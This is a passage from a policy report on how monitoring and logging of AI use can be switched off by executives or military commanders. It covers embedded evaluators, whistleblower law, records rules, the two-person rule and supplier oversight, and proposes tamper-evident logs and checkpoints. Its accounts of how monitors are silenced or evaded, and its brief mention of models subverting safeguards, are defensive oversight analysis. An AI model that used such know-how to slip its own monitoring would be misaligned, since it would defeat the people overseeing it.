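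Money could threaten that independence, because an evaluator with a large contract to lose has a reason to stay quiet about an exemption for the chief executive. METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for this work, although AI companies give it free use of their models. Anthropic has also named Accenture, a consulting firm, as an embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

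Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to banking, where regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison is useful but flatters Anthropic, because a bank cannot send away inspectors who have legal powers, while METR is at Anthropic by agreement. Reuters notes that Anthropic and OpenAI also choose who carries out the reviews.

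### Evaluators inside OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first assessors. The assessors can use some of the same resources as OpenAI's researchers, including source code, unreleased models and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

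The arrangements are temporary, and each covers a limited subject. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and has preliminarily agreed with the company to assess its monitors as well. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of them.

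Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise to give them access like an employee's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of the assessors' teams and choose which staff the assessors speak to, a restriction that supports Mowshowitz's conclusion.

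If an employee outside the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Assessors also cannot read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, who is quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026, republished by HeadTopics). OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

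Suppose an engineer wants to tell one of Apollo's evaluators that the chief executive's account is exempt from logging. If the engineer is not on the approved list, OpenAI will learn about the contact before the evaluator hears the details. Even if the engineer is on the list, Apollo may publish what it hears only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. Disclosing the refusal is better than silence, but it would probably take weeks.

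Publication may take even longer, because OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before the findings come out, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This delay is sensible for a security flaw that outsiders could exploit, but it makes little sense for an exemption that the chief executive could end immediately.

The assessments also focus mostly on the models. Apollo, for example, will examine whether models have tried to subvert OpenAI's safeguards during internal use. Evaluators may not notice that an executive has had the logging switched off unless they are looking for it.

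Evaluators at either company might therefore eventually discover the chief executive's exemption, but neither company could count on them to do so within a day. They would be much more useful if the gateway sent them the same automatic notices and daily list of settings as the witness, and if their agreement let them tell a regulator immediately, without the company's consent.

### Whistleblowers

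The two engineers know about the exemption from the start, so they could report it sooner than any auditor. But the chief executive chose them because they were willing to help.

The chance of a leak therefore depends heavily on how many people need to know. If each person who knows has a 10% chance of telling an outsider within a day, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 19% with two people and 65% with ten. Separation of duties makes whistleblowing more likely because more people have to take part. If AI systems do the engineers' work, the chance falls to zero unless the company has set up those systems to alert someone. Forethought recommends doing this for requests to help with a coup.

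The 10% figure depends on what people think will happen to them. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, employees who believe Balesni's will be slower to contact an evaluator.

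California's SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models, bars developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company who can investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and tell their officers and directors about the reports at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company does not have to share it with that person.

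An employee reporting a chief executive would need this last rule. However, the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who maintains the gateway might not qualify. It may also be hard to argue that one missing log is a specific and substantial danger. A law could solve both problems by protecting anyone who reports that a company has switched off monitoring it had promised to keep.

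### Logging and audit duties in law

None of the rules in this table explicitly forbids a company to switch off its internal monitoring.

| Rule | In force | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | A high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its life |
| EU AI Act, Article 19 | Same dates | The system's provider must keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
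| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Same dates | An organisation that uses the system must keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and developers must report critical safety incidents |
| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026, voluntary | Companies work with an independent external auditor or evaluator |

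The three EU articles were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law delayed them. They will apply first to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as selecting job applicants or judging who can have a loan, and later to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Other EU or national laws can change the six-month minimum.

A company that turned off the logging of a high-risk system would probably breach the Act, since it would not have the logs it is required to keep. The fine can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But a chief executive who asks a general model for help with strategy or code is not using what the Act calls a high-risk system. The Act also excludes research and development on a model before it reaches the market. The articles would therefore rarely cover the chief executive in the test.

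SB 53 comes closer because it covers the developers of the largest models and some of the risks from their internal use. It does not require them to log that use, but a large developer must follow its own published framework. If a developer commits in its framework to logging all internal use, secretly exempting the chief executive would break the law. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is a small sum for a large AI company, and a company can avoid this liability by never making the commitment.

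California normally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must inform an authority within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The definition does not mention an executive who switches off the same monitoring, so the state does not require a report when that happens.

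Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House accord. It has helped bring evaluators into companies, and both Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and OpenAI's announcement of its assessors mention it. But the accord is voluntary, so nobody can sue a company for breaking it, and a company could meet the commitment to work with an auditor by having one visit once a year.

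Criminal law is much harsher, but only for some acts. Under a 2002 US statute, anyone who destroys, alters or falsifies a record to obstruct a federal investigation, including one they expect but that has not yet begun, can go to prison for up to 20 years. With the Federal Trade Commission already investigating AI companies, an engineer ordered to delete the chief executive's conversations to keep them from investigators would have a strong reason to refuse, because obeying would risk a long prison sentence.

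The statute is much less useful when nobody made a record. Prosecutors also have to prove intent, and an exemption on grounds of confidentiality gives the chief executive an innocent explanation. A duty to create the record would close this gap, and US financial firms have had such a duty for decades.

### Unrecorded messages at financial firms

US securities firms must keep copies of messages about their business, generally for at least three years. They record company email and approved chat systems, and they forbid staff to discuss business elsewhere. Investigators found that employees had still discussed business for years by text message and WhatsApp on their own phones.

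In the first large case, in December 2021, J.P. Morgan Securities admitted the failures and agreed to pay $125 million to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), while the bank paid another $75 million to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. The SEC found that managing directors and other senior supervisors, who were responsible for making sure that others followed the policy, had used their personal devices in this way.

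The same pattern appeared across the industry. In September 2022, the SEC announced penalties of $1.1 billion against 16 firms, and again found that supervisors and senior executives had taken part. By the autumn of 2024, it had charged more than 100 firms since the first case, with penalties of more than $2 billion. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission had imposed more than $1 billion in additional penalties, often on the same banks. Twelve more firms agreed to pay the SEC over $63 million in January 2025.

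The cases do not show that most of these messages hid wrongdoing. Many people probably used their phones because clients did, or because they were working from home during the pandemic. Two SEC commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, questioned in 2024 whether firms could comply perfectly. Still, the firms had written policies, training and a clear legal duty, and for years these did not stop their own supervisors from sending such messages.

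A rule is especially weak when the people who enforce it also break it. A junior trader whose manager sends a business question on WhatsApp can hardly refuse to answer, and would normally report the breach to that same manager. Other staff see that nothing happens and conclude that the rule does not matter. At an AI company, engineers who know that leadership uses an unlogged copy of the model may likewise stop asking for approval.

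The firms' recording systems mostly worked as designed. The messages were missing because people used channels that the systems did not cover, so a check of the stored records would have found nothing wrong. Investigators can still get a text message from the recipient's phone, but a chief executive's conversation with an AI model has no human recipient. If the company runs the model on its own machines and does not record the conversation, there may be no copy. An AI company therefore needs an independent count of its leaders' use even more than a bank does.

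The penalties fell mainly on the firms, and so on their shareholders. The two that JPMorgan paid in 2021 came to about 0.4% of its $48 billion profit that year. A supervisor who finds WhatsApp convenient has little reason to care about a penalty that small when shareholders pay it. A penalty on the executive who ordered an exemption would deter much more, even if it were far smaller.

The SEC rewarded honesty in some cases. In September 2024, Qatalyst Partners, an investment bank, paid no penalty because it had reported its own failures, fixed them and cooperated. A law on AI monitoring could also spare companies a penalty if they tell the regulator within 24 hours that the logging of a leader's account has stopped. The notice should be automatic, because otherwise the people with the most to hide would decide whether to send it.

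## Military chains of command and how they differ from companies

It is harder to count on soldiers than on company employees to object when a superior wants monitoring switched off, because soldiers can go to prison for refusing an order. A banker who refuses to discuss business on WhatsApp risks, at worst, losing the job.

Suppose an army headquarters uses an AI model on a classified network to help plan air strikes. The commanding general tells the sergeant who runs the log store to stop recording what the general's staff ask the model. The general is both the sergeant's superior and a monitored party, like the chief executive at the company.

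### When an order to stop logging is unlawful

In the US armed forces, wilfully disobeying a superior officer's lawful order carries up to five years in prison, and in wartime a court-martial can impose the death penalty. Enlisted members also can't resign in protest, because an enlistment lasts for years and leaving without permission is another crime.

The sergeant has to obey only lawful orders, but must judge which orders are lawful. Under the Manual for Courts-Martial, the rulebook for US military trials, courts presume that an order about military duties is lawful unless it is patently illegal. A sergeant who refuses an order that a judge later finds lawful is guilty. Obedience to an unlawful order is a defence unless the sergeant knew, or any person of ordinary sense would have known, that it was unlawful. Obeying is therefore much safer when the law is unclear.

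An order to destroy records is the easiest to recognise as illegal. Wilfully and unlawfully destroying a federal record carries up to three years in prison, and the obstruction law that applies to companies also applies here. If an inspector has asked for last week's conversations and the general orders the sergeant to delete them, the sergeant should refuse.

An order to stop making new records is harder to judge. Federal law requires agencies to document their decisions and essential transactions adequately, so the general probably can't lawfully stop all recording of conversations that shape air strikes. But agencies have wide discretion over what counts as adequate, and few sergeants could say whether the law covers a log of the software tools the model used. Since 2012, presidential policy has also required agencies to monitor what users do on classified networks, and a blanket exemption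 for the general's staff would be hard to reconcile with that policy.

The purpose of the order matters too. US orders must relate to military duty, so the general can't lawfully stop the logging merely to hide private use of the model. Under German law, which is more explicit, soldiers are not guilty of disobedience if they ignore an order that serves no official purpose, and they must not obey an order that would involve a crime. But a general with something to hide will not admit that purpose, and can plausibly cite "operational security" to explain almost any gap in the records.

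Armed forces can use the duty to obey to protect monitoring. If a regulation from the defence secretary forbids commanders to interrupt logging, a sergeant can refuse a general's order to switch it off, because the secretary outranks the general. The regulation should be short enough for the sergeant to read out to the general, and it should name a military lawyer outside the general's command whom the sergeant can call at any hour. This may protect the sergeant better than a company policy protects an engineer, because ignoring a company policy is not usually a crime. The regulation cannot bind the secretary, who can rewrite it.

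All of this also assumes that the operator is a person. Forethought warns that replacing military personnel with AI systems loyal to one leader would remove the check that comes from people's ability to refuse orders.

### Secrecy and radio silence

An engineer who tells an outsider about an unlogged account may be breaking a contract, but a sergeant who tells a journalist which secret operations went unlogged may be committing a serious crime. Most auditors and academics cannot see secret military records, and even an official with the right security clearance needs a reason to see them.

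Checkpoints suit this problem because they would let a civilian body outside the armed forces, such as GAO, witness a classified log without reading it. The log's growth might still reveal sensitive information, since a busy night at headquarters could precede an attack. The system can hide this by sending checkpoints at fixed times and adding dummy entries so that the log grows at a constant rate.

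Commanders also control many of the machines. If a general's staff run both the model and the log store, the general can silence the monitoring without help from anyone outside the command. It would be better if the log store were run by a defence-wide agency that doesn't report to the general. Even then, both the agency and the general answer to the defence secretary.

Military crews can have a legitimate reason to stop transmitting during combat. An enemy can locate a warship by its radio signals, so the crew may need to stay silent for days. A heartbeat signal would give away the ship's position. A model that needed a permit from shore every 30 seconds would shut down during that silence, when the crew might need it most.

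However, during radio silence the ship only has to stop transmitting records. It can still collect and store them. If the crew makes 2,000 requests a day to a model on board during 20 days of silence, the 40,000 records would take up only 2 gigabytes, even at 50 kilobytes each, so a lack of space would not justify losing them.

The ship's recorder can use the changing keys described earlier to protect its entries from the crew, while the navy keeps the starting key ashore. The recorder can also encrypt the entries so only people ashore can read them, in case an enemy captures the ship. A captain could still smash the recorder or switch it off. A sealed unit with its own battery, like an aircraft's flight recorder, would make this harder, and the attempt would leave evidence.

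Military units can stay silent after the reason for silence has passed. US warships used to keep AIS, the system that broadcasts a vessel's position, switched off even in busy shipping lanes in peacetime. In June 2017, the destroyer USS *Fitzgerald* was not broadcasting its position when it collided with a container ship off Japan, and seven sailors died. Investigators mainly blamed poor watchkeeping, but after another fatal collision that August, the Navy told its ships to broadcast in heavy traffic. An order to stop sending logs should therefore have an end date, and someone outside the ship should decide whether to extend it. The ship can receive that decision without transmitting.

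### The nuclear two-person rule

Armed forces already have a strict version of dual authorisation. Under the US two-person rule, at least two authorised people must be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon, and each must know enough to recognise when the other does something wrong. At a missile launch centre, two officers must turn their keys together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. Normally, a crew at a second launch centre must do the same before any missile launches.

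Many weapons also have coded locks, called permissive action links. The weapon will not arm without the code, which its guards do not have. In 1962, President Kennedy ordered these locks for US nuclear weapons in Europe, partly out of concern that an ally or a rogue officer might use a weapon without permission.

The requirement that both people understand the task also works well for monitoring. If the sergeant needs a second person's approval to change the logging, a clerk who types in a password on request adds little protection. The second person should be able to read the change and see that it excludes the general's account.

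Locks also need outside checks, because their owners may find them inconvenient. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed that the Air Force kept the launch codes for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977 to avoid delaying a launch. The Air Force later denied ever using such a code. Outsiders cannot easily settle the question because the records are secret.

The larger limit of these safeguards is that they protect against unauthorised acts by subordinates. The US president has sole authority to order a nuclear strike and doesn't need anyone else to agree. The launch crew checks that the order is authentic but doesn't judge whether it is wise. In 1973, Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to launch missiles, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the training and later discharged him.

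An officer may still refuse an illegal order to launch. Robert Kehler, a retired general who had commanded US nuclear forces, told a Senate committee this in 2017. When a senator asked what would happen after a refusal, Kehler said he didn't know exactly.

Requiring two people to approve any change to logging would stop a sergeant who acted alone, but a general could order both of them to approve it. As the earlier arithmetic on threshold approval showed, adding approvers helps little when one superior can give orders to all of them. The problem is worse in an armed force than in a company, because an approver who refuses may face a court-martial. At least one approver needs to be a civilian who answers to a different branch of government.

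### Inspectors general and the Signal messages

Most large US federal agencies have an inspector general, who investigates misconduct and reports to both the head of the agency and Congress. The Pentagon's inspector general can investigate the defence secretary's conduct, which a sergeant could not safely do.

To protect national security, the law lets the defence secretary stop some of the inspector general's inquiries, such as those that need access to sensitive operational plans. The inspector general must then tell congressional committees within 30 days, and the secretary must give them reasons. The arrangement is tamper-evident, in this report's terms, because the secretary cannot lawfully stop an inquiry without Congress being told.

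A similar rule covers the inspectors themselves. The president can dismiss an inspector general but must give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons. On 24 January 2025, President Trump immediately dismissed about 17 of them, including the Pentagon's, without that notice. Eight sued, and in September 2025 a federal judge ruled that the dismissals had broken the law. The judge declined to reinstate the inspectors, partly because the president could give proper notice and dismiss them again.

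The notice rule failed because breaking it had no effect on the dismissals. A stronger law would make any dismissal without notice invalid and keep the inspector general in post until the 30-day notice period had passed. It is uncertain whether the courts would let Congress limit the president's power in this way.

The inspector general's office still investigated the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, later that year, after the chair and the senior Democrat of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked for an inquiry. On 15 March 2025, Hegseth had used Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to tell other senior officials about coming air strikes in Yemen. The national security adviser had accidentally added a journalist, Jeffrey Goldberg of The Atlantic, to the group chat.

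The inspector general's December 2025 report found that Hegseth had sent the number of aircraft and the strike times two to four hours before the strikes. Some of this matched information that the military had classified as secret, although the inspector general accepted that the secretary had the authority to declassify it. Hegseth broke Pentagon rules and put US pilots and their mission at risk by using his personal phone and an unapproved app. His office also failed to keep the messages as official records, which the law requires.

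Hegseth declined an interview and sent a written statement instead. The Pentagon could provide only some of the messages because the app had automatically deleted others, so the investigators relied on the copies The Atlantic had published. Hegseth called the outcome a total exoneration, which is hard to reconcile with the findings.

As at the banks, the messages went through a channel that the official systems didn't cover. The best remaining record belonged to an outsider who had received the messages by mistake, and a conversation with an AI model would have had no accidental recipient. An armed force that wants to monitor its leaders' use of AI must therefore check for use outside the official systems, including on private accounts.

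The case also shows that penalties can be lighter for people higher in the chain of command. Officers who sent such messages could have faced a court-martial, but Hegseth, as a civilian, is not subject to military criminal law, and he kept his post.

### Congress and protected disclosures

Congress controls the Pentagon's money and can demand documents and testimony. Its members can see much secret information, but they usually have to know what to ask for. A committee is unlikely to ask about logs of the general's AI use if nobody has told it that the logs stopped.

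In November 2026, Trump directed federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress requests information about their government work and to coordinate with it on the request, according to a news item on Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*. If a congressional committee asked an AI supplier whether the Pentagon had switched off its monitoring, the White House would learn of the question and could press the supplier to delay its answer.

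Congress's interest also depends on who controls it. Democrats won both chambers in November and will take over the defence committees on 3 January 2027 (Greenberg Traurig, *Defense Readout*, 2026). They have promised intense oversight of the Pentagon, including its contracts, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). That may strengthen the check for a while, but monitoring is not dependable if it works only under a divided government.

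The sergeant can report wrongdoing without waiting for a committee to ask. US law protects service members who report it to a member of Congress or an inspector general, and forbids commanders to obstruct lawful contact with either. So the sergeant can obey the order, if it isn't clearly illegal, and report it the same day. Fear of retaliation can still discourage people from reporting. In September 2025, Hegseth said that the inspector general system had been turned into a weapon and promised to end anonymous complaints.

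The House of Representatives has proposed an extra channel for reporting AI failures. Its version of the annual defence bill, passed on 22 July 2026, includes a programme to identify and fix AI failures throughout the Pentagon, according to *Rep. Sara Jacobs Introduces Bipartisan Legislation to Address AI Weaknesses and Failures* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). An earlier draft protected people who report problems, but *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026) points out that many details were vague. It would help if the final law named disabling monitoring as a reportable incident, because deliberately switching off a log may not count as an AI failure.

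### Germany's parliamentary commissioner

Germany's Parliamentary Commissioner for the Armed Forces works outside the chain of command, and their only job is to oversee the military. The office dates from 1956, when the country was rebuilding its military after the Nazi period. Parliament elects the commissioner for five years, and only parliament can dismiss them.

Any soldier can write to the commissioner without telling a superior. The commissioner can visit any unit unannounced and demand files from the defence ministry. The ministry may refuse only for compelling reasons of secrecy, and the minister must justify a refusal before parliament's defence committee.

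The commissioner cannot give orders to the armed forces, so could not make the general turn the logging back on. But a German defence minister cannot dismiss the commissioner, whereas a US president can dismiss the Pentagon's inspector general and the defence secretary can stop some inquiries. This independence matters more than the power to give orders if the monitoring system is meant to make a shutdown visible.

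The commissioner mostly deals with matters such as soldiers' complaints, equipment and leadership, and it is unclear how well the office would handle AI logs. The office would need technical staff and automatic notice of every change to the logging. Otherwise, it would depend on a soldier who understood the change and was willing to write to the commissioner.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

An AI supplier may be well placed to notice when monitoring stops, because generals cannot court-martial its staff. But this depends heavily on where the model runs and who can see the records, as two suppliers' dealings with the Pentagon in 2026 show.

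Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on the US government's classified networks, according to *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security users. The terms allowed some uses that Anthropic forbids for ordinary customers, such as offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

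The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the monitoring of Claude Gov, based on facts that neither side disputed. A limited monitor gives each prompt a risk score, but it cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores or the prompts. Once the model is in use, Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down. The limits in the terms of use are purely contractual.

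Anthropic therefore could not check whether its two prohibitions were being followed. If a military unit had used Claude to track Americans on a large scale, the monitor might have recorded a high score, but only the Pentagon or the companies that hosted the model could have seen it. A commander could have had the monitor removed without changing what Anthropic knew.

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. A little over an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Later that day, Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He accused Anthropic of trying to "seize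 veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

A Pentagon memo warned that Anthropic might disable the model or change its behaviour during an operation. The government later dropped its claim that the company could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Government officials had also said that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic said the Pentagon would have to call it in real time for an exception to one of its two limits. That account supports the complaint about a veto better than the manipulation claim does, because a commander could need an answer within minutes.

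The courts have split. On 27 August 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under another law. According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court accepted the concern that people might die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. The majority did not require hostile intent by Anthropic, but the dissenting judge would have.

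The designation from the second case remains in force. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and Morse (2026) thinks the court probably will (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

### OpenAI's agreement for classified networks

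OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day Anthropic's deadline expired. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a very different arrangement. The Pentagon may use the models for all lawful purposes, but only through the cloud, and OpenAI runs the safety software around them. That software includes classifiers (programs that sort requests by type), which OpenAI can update. The company says this lets it independently check that the Pentagon doesn't cross three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions.

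OpenAI also has engineers and safety researchers with security clearances "in the loop" and says it could end the contract if the government broke its terms. If all this works as described, OpenAI has a far better chance than Anthropic of noticing when a unit's use goes unmonitored. The general in the example couldn't simply order OpenAI's staff to switch off a classifier.

But OpenAI's announcement does not explain who stores the logs, how long they last, or whether its researchers can read the prompts. It also does not explain whom the researchers should tell if they find a violation. The researchers need security clearances, which the government controls, so the Pentagon could perhaps remove an inconvenient researcher by withdrawing their clearance. If the evidence of a violation were secret, OpenAI might end the contract without being able to tell the public why.

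The contract's wording also limits what monitoring can prove. Under the contract, the system "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance. A log can show that an analyst searched location data about Americans, but rarely what the analyst intended.

According to the California ruling, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the agreement's safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memo that The Information published. He was criticising a rival that had just won the business Anthropic was losing, and too little of the contract language is public to show whether he was right.

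### Whether a supplier should be a check

Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI makes surveillance possible that existing law did not anticipate. On this view, restricting a model to lawful uses is too weak a limit. A supplier knows how its model tends to fail, and its staff can refuse to help without facing a court-martial. If the Pentagon hides what it does with a model, the supplier may be the only party outside government that could find out.

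The opposing argument is that nobody elected the supplier. The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in the appeals court, argues that decisions about war must stay with officials accountable to the president and the people. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* adds that a supplier who can withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage. A company could also change its rules under a new owner, or under pressure from investors or another government.

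The argument against a supplier's veto is strong, because soldiers should not have to ask a company for permission in the middle of a battle. The argument is much weaker against a supplier that only counts requests and reports when the records stop, because that supplier cannot block an operation. It is therefore better to separate the power to refuse requests from the power to detect missing records. The supplier could send an hourly count to an official outside the Pentagon, who would compare it with the Pentagon's log. If a tenth of the requests had no record, the official could discover this without either of them reading a prompt.

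A supplier should not be the only check, though, because it could lose too much business in a dispute with the Pentagon. In July 2025, Anthropic won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Eight months later, it faced the loss of its federal business and a ban on dealings with defence contractors. Whatever the courts finally decide, other suppliers have seen that risk and may hesitate to report a missing log unless the law requires them to.

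### Senate bill S. 5601

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced S. 5601 on 29 September 2026. The bill would require the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers to report within 72 hours any security incident that poses an acute risk to national security, according to The Vanguard USA. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes what appears to be the same bill and says it would also have the defence secretary issue voluntary guidance for large AI contractors.

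The bill went to the Senate Armed Services Committee and had not become law by late October. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it or add it to another bill. The annual defence bill is the obvious candidate, and negotiators were still working on its final text in November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*.

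An earlier bill from Gillibrand went further in some ways. It would require suppliers to report security breaches within three days and worrying model behaviour within seven (Defense One, 2026). For certain high-consequence uses of AI, the Pentagon would normally have to give Congress's defence committees 15 days' notice and identify who was accountable.

Reports from suppliers would help the Pentagon learn about stolen models and agents that misbehave. They would do little about the general, because they would go to the Pentagon, where the general works. Neither bill appears to require a report to Congress when the Pentagon switches off its own monitoring. A short amendment could require one and allow a secret version for operations that need it.

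### Which protections transfer

The table compares a US AI company with the US armed forces.

| | AI company | Armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| Who can order monitoring off | The chief executive, or a manager above the operator | A commander, on systems they control; the defence secretary or the president, on any system |
| Duty to obey | Refusing can cost the operator their job | Refusing a lawful order is a crime |
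| Outside visibility | Evaluators see what the company allows, and regulators see what the law requires | Inspectors general and Congress see some secret records, usually afterwards; the public sees very little |
| Penalties | Mostly fines on the company, but prison for destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation | The same criminal law, plus courts-martial for people in uniform; for top civilians, often only political consequences |
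| Who stands above the top superior | The board and shareholders, with regulators and courts outside the company | Nobody in the executive branch stands above the president; Congress, courts and voters are outside it |

The protections that transfer best to the military are technical ones that do not require anyone to refuse an order. Hash chains, changing keys and checkpoints work the same way on a military network. Independent counts also work if the person who compares them has a clearance and does not answer to the commander.

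Fail-closed designs, which stop a model when its log stops, suit only some military systems. A model that helps staff write reports or search personnel files can stop, just as it would at a company. A model that helps a ship defend itself should keep running and save its records for later. Commanders will be tempted to describe every use as combat, so someone outside the command should decide in advance which systems may keep running when their logs stop.

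Protections that depend on staff objections transfer worst from companies to armed forces. At a company, adding people to the approval process makes a refusal or a leak more likely. In an armed force, those people may all have a legal duty to obey the same commander, and secrecy limits whom they can tell. Public reports by outside evaluators also transfer poorly, because much of what the evaluators find would have to stay secret.

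Companies could borrow some military protections. A law could protect any employee who tells a regulator about disabled monitoring, as US law protects a soldier who tells a member of Congress. Companies could also copy the rule that a US defence secretary who stops an inquiry must tell Congress why. A chief executive who ended an internal investigation into their own use of AI would then have to give the regulator reasons.

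A company's board can dismiss its chief executive within a day, but removing a president, who heads the military chain of command, takes an election or an impeachment. The president can also dismiss or give orders to nearly everyone in the executive branch who might object. If monitoring stops, Congress must therefore be notified automatically, without any official in the executive branch deciding to send the notice.

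The dismissals of January 2025 suggest that notice alone is not enough. Congress could fund military AI on the condition that money for non-combat uses stops if checkpoints fail to arrive for longer than an agreed period. An administration might ignore the condition, but it would then be spending money that Congress had not approved, and suppliers would know they might not get paid.
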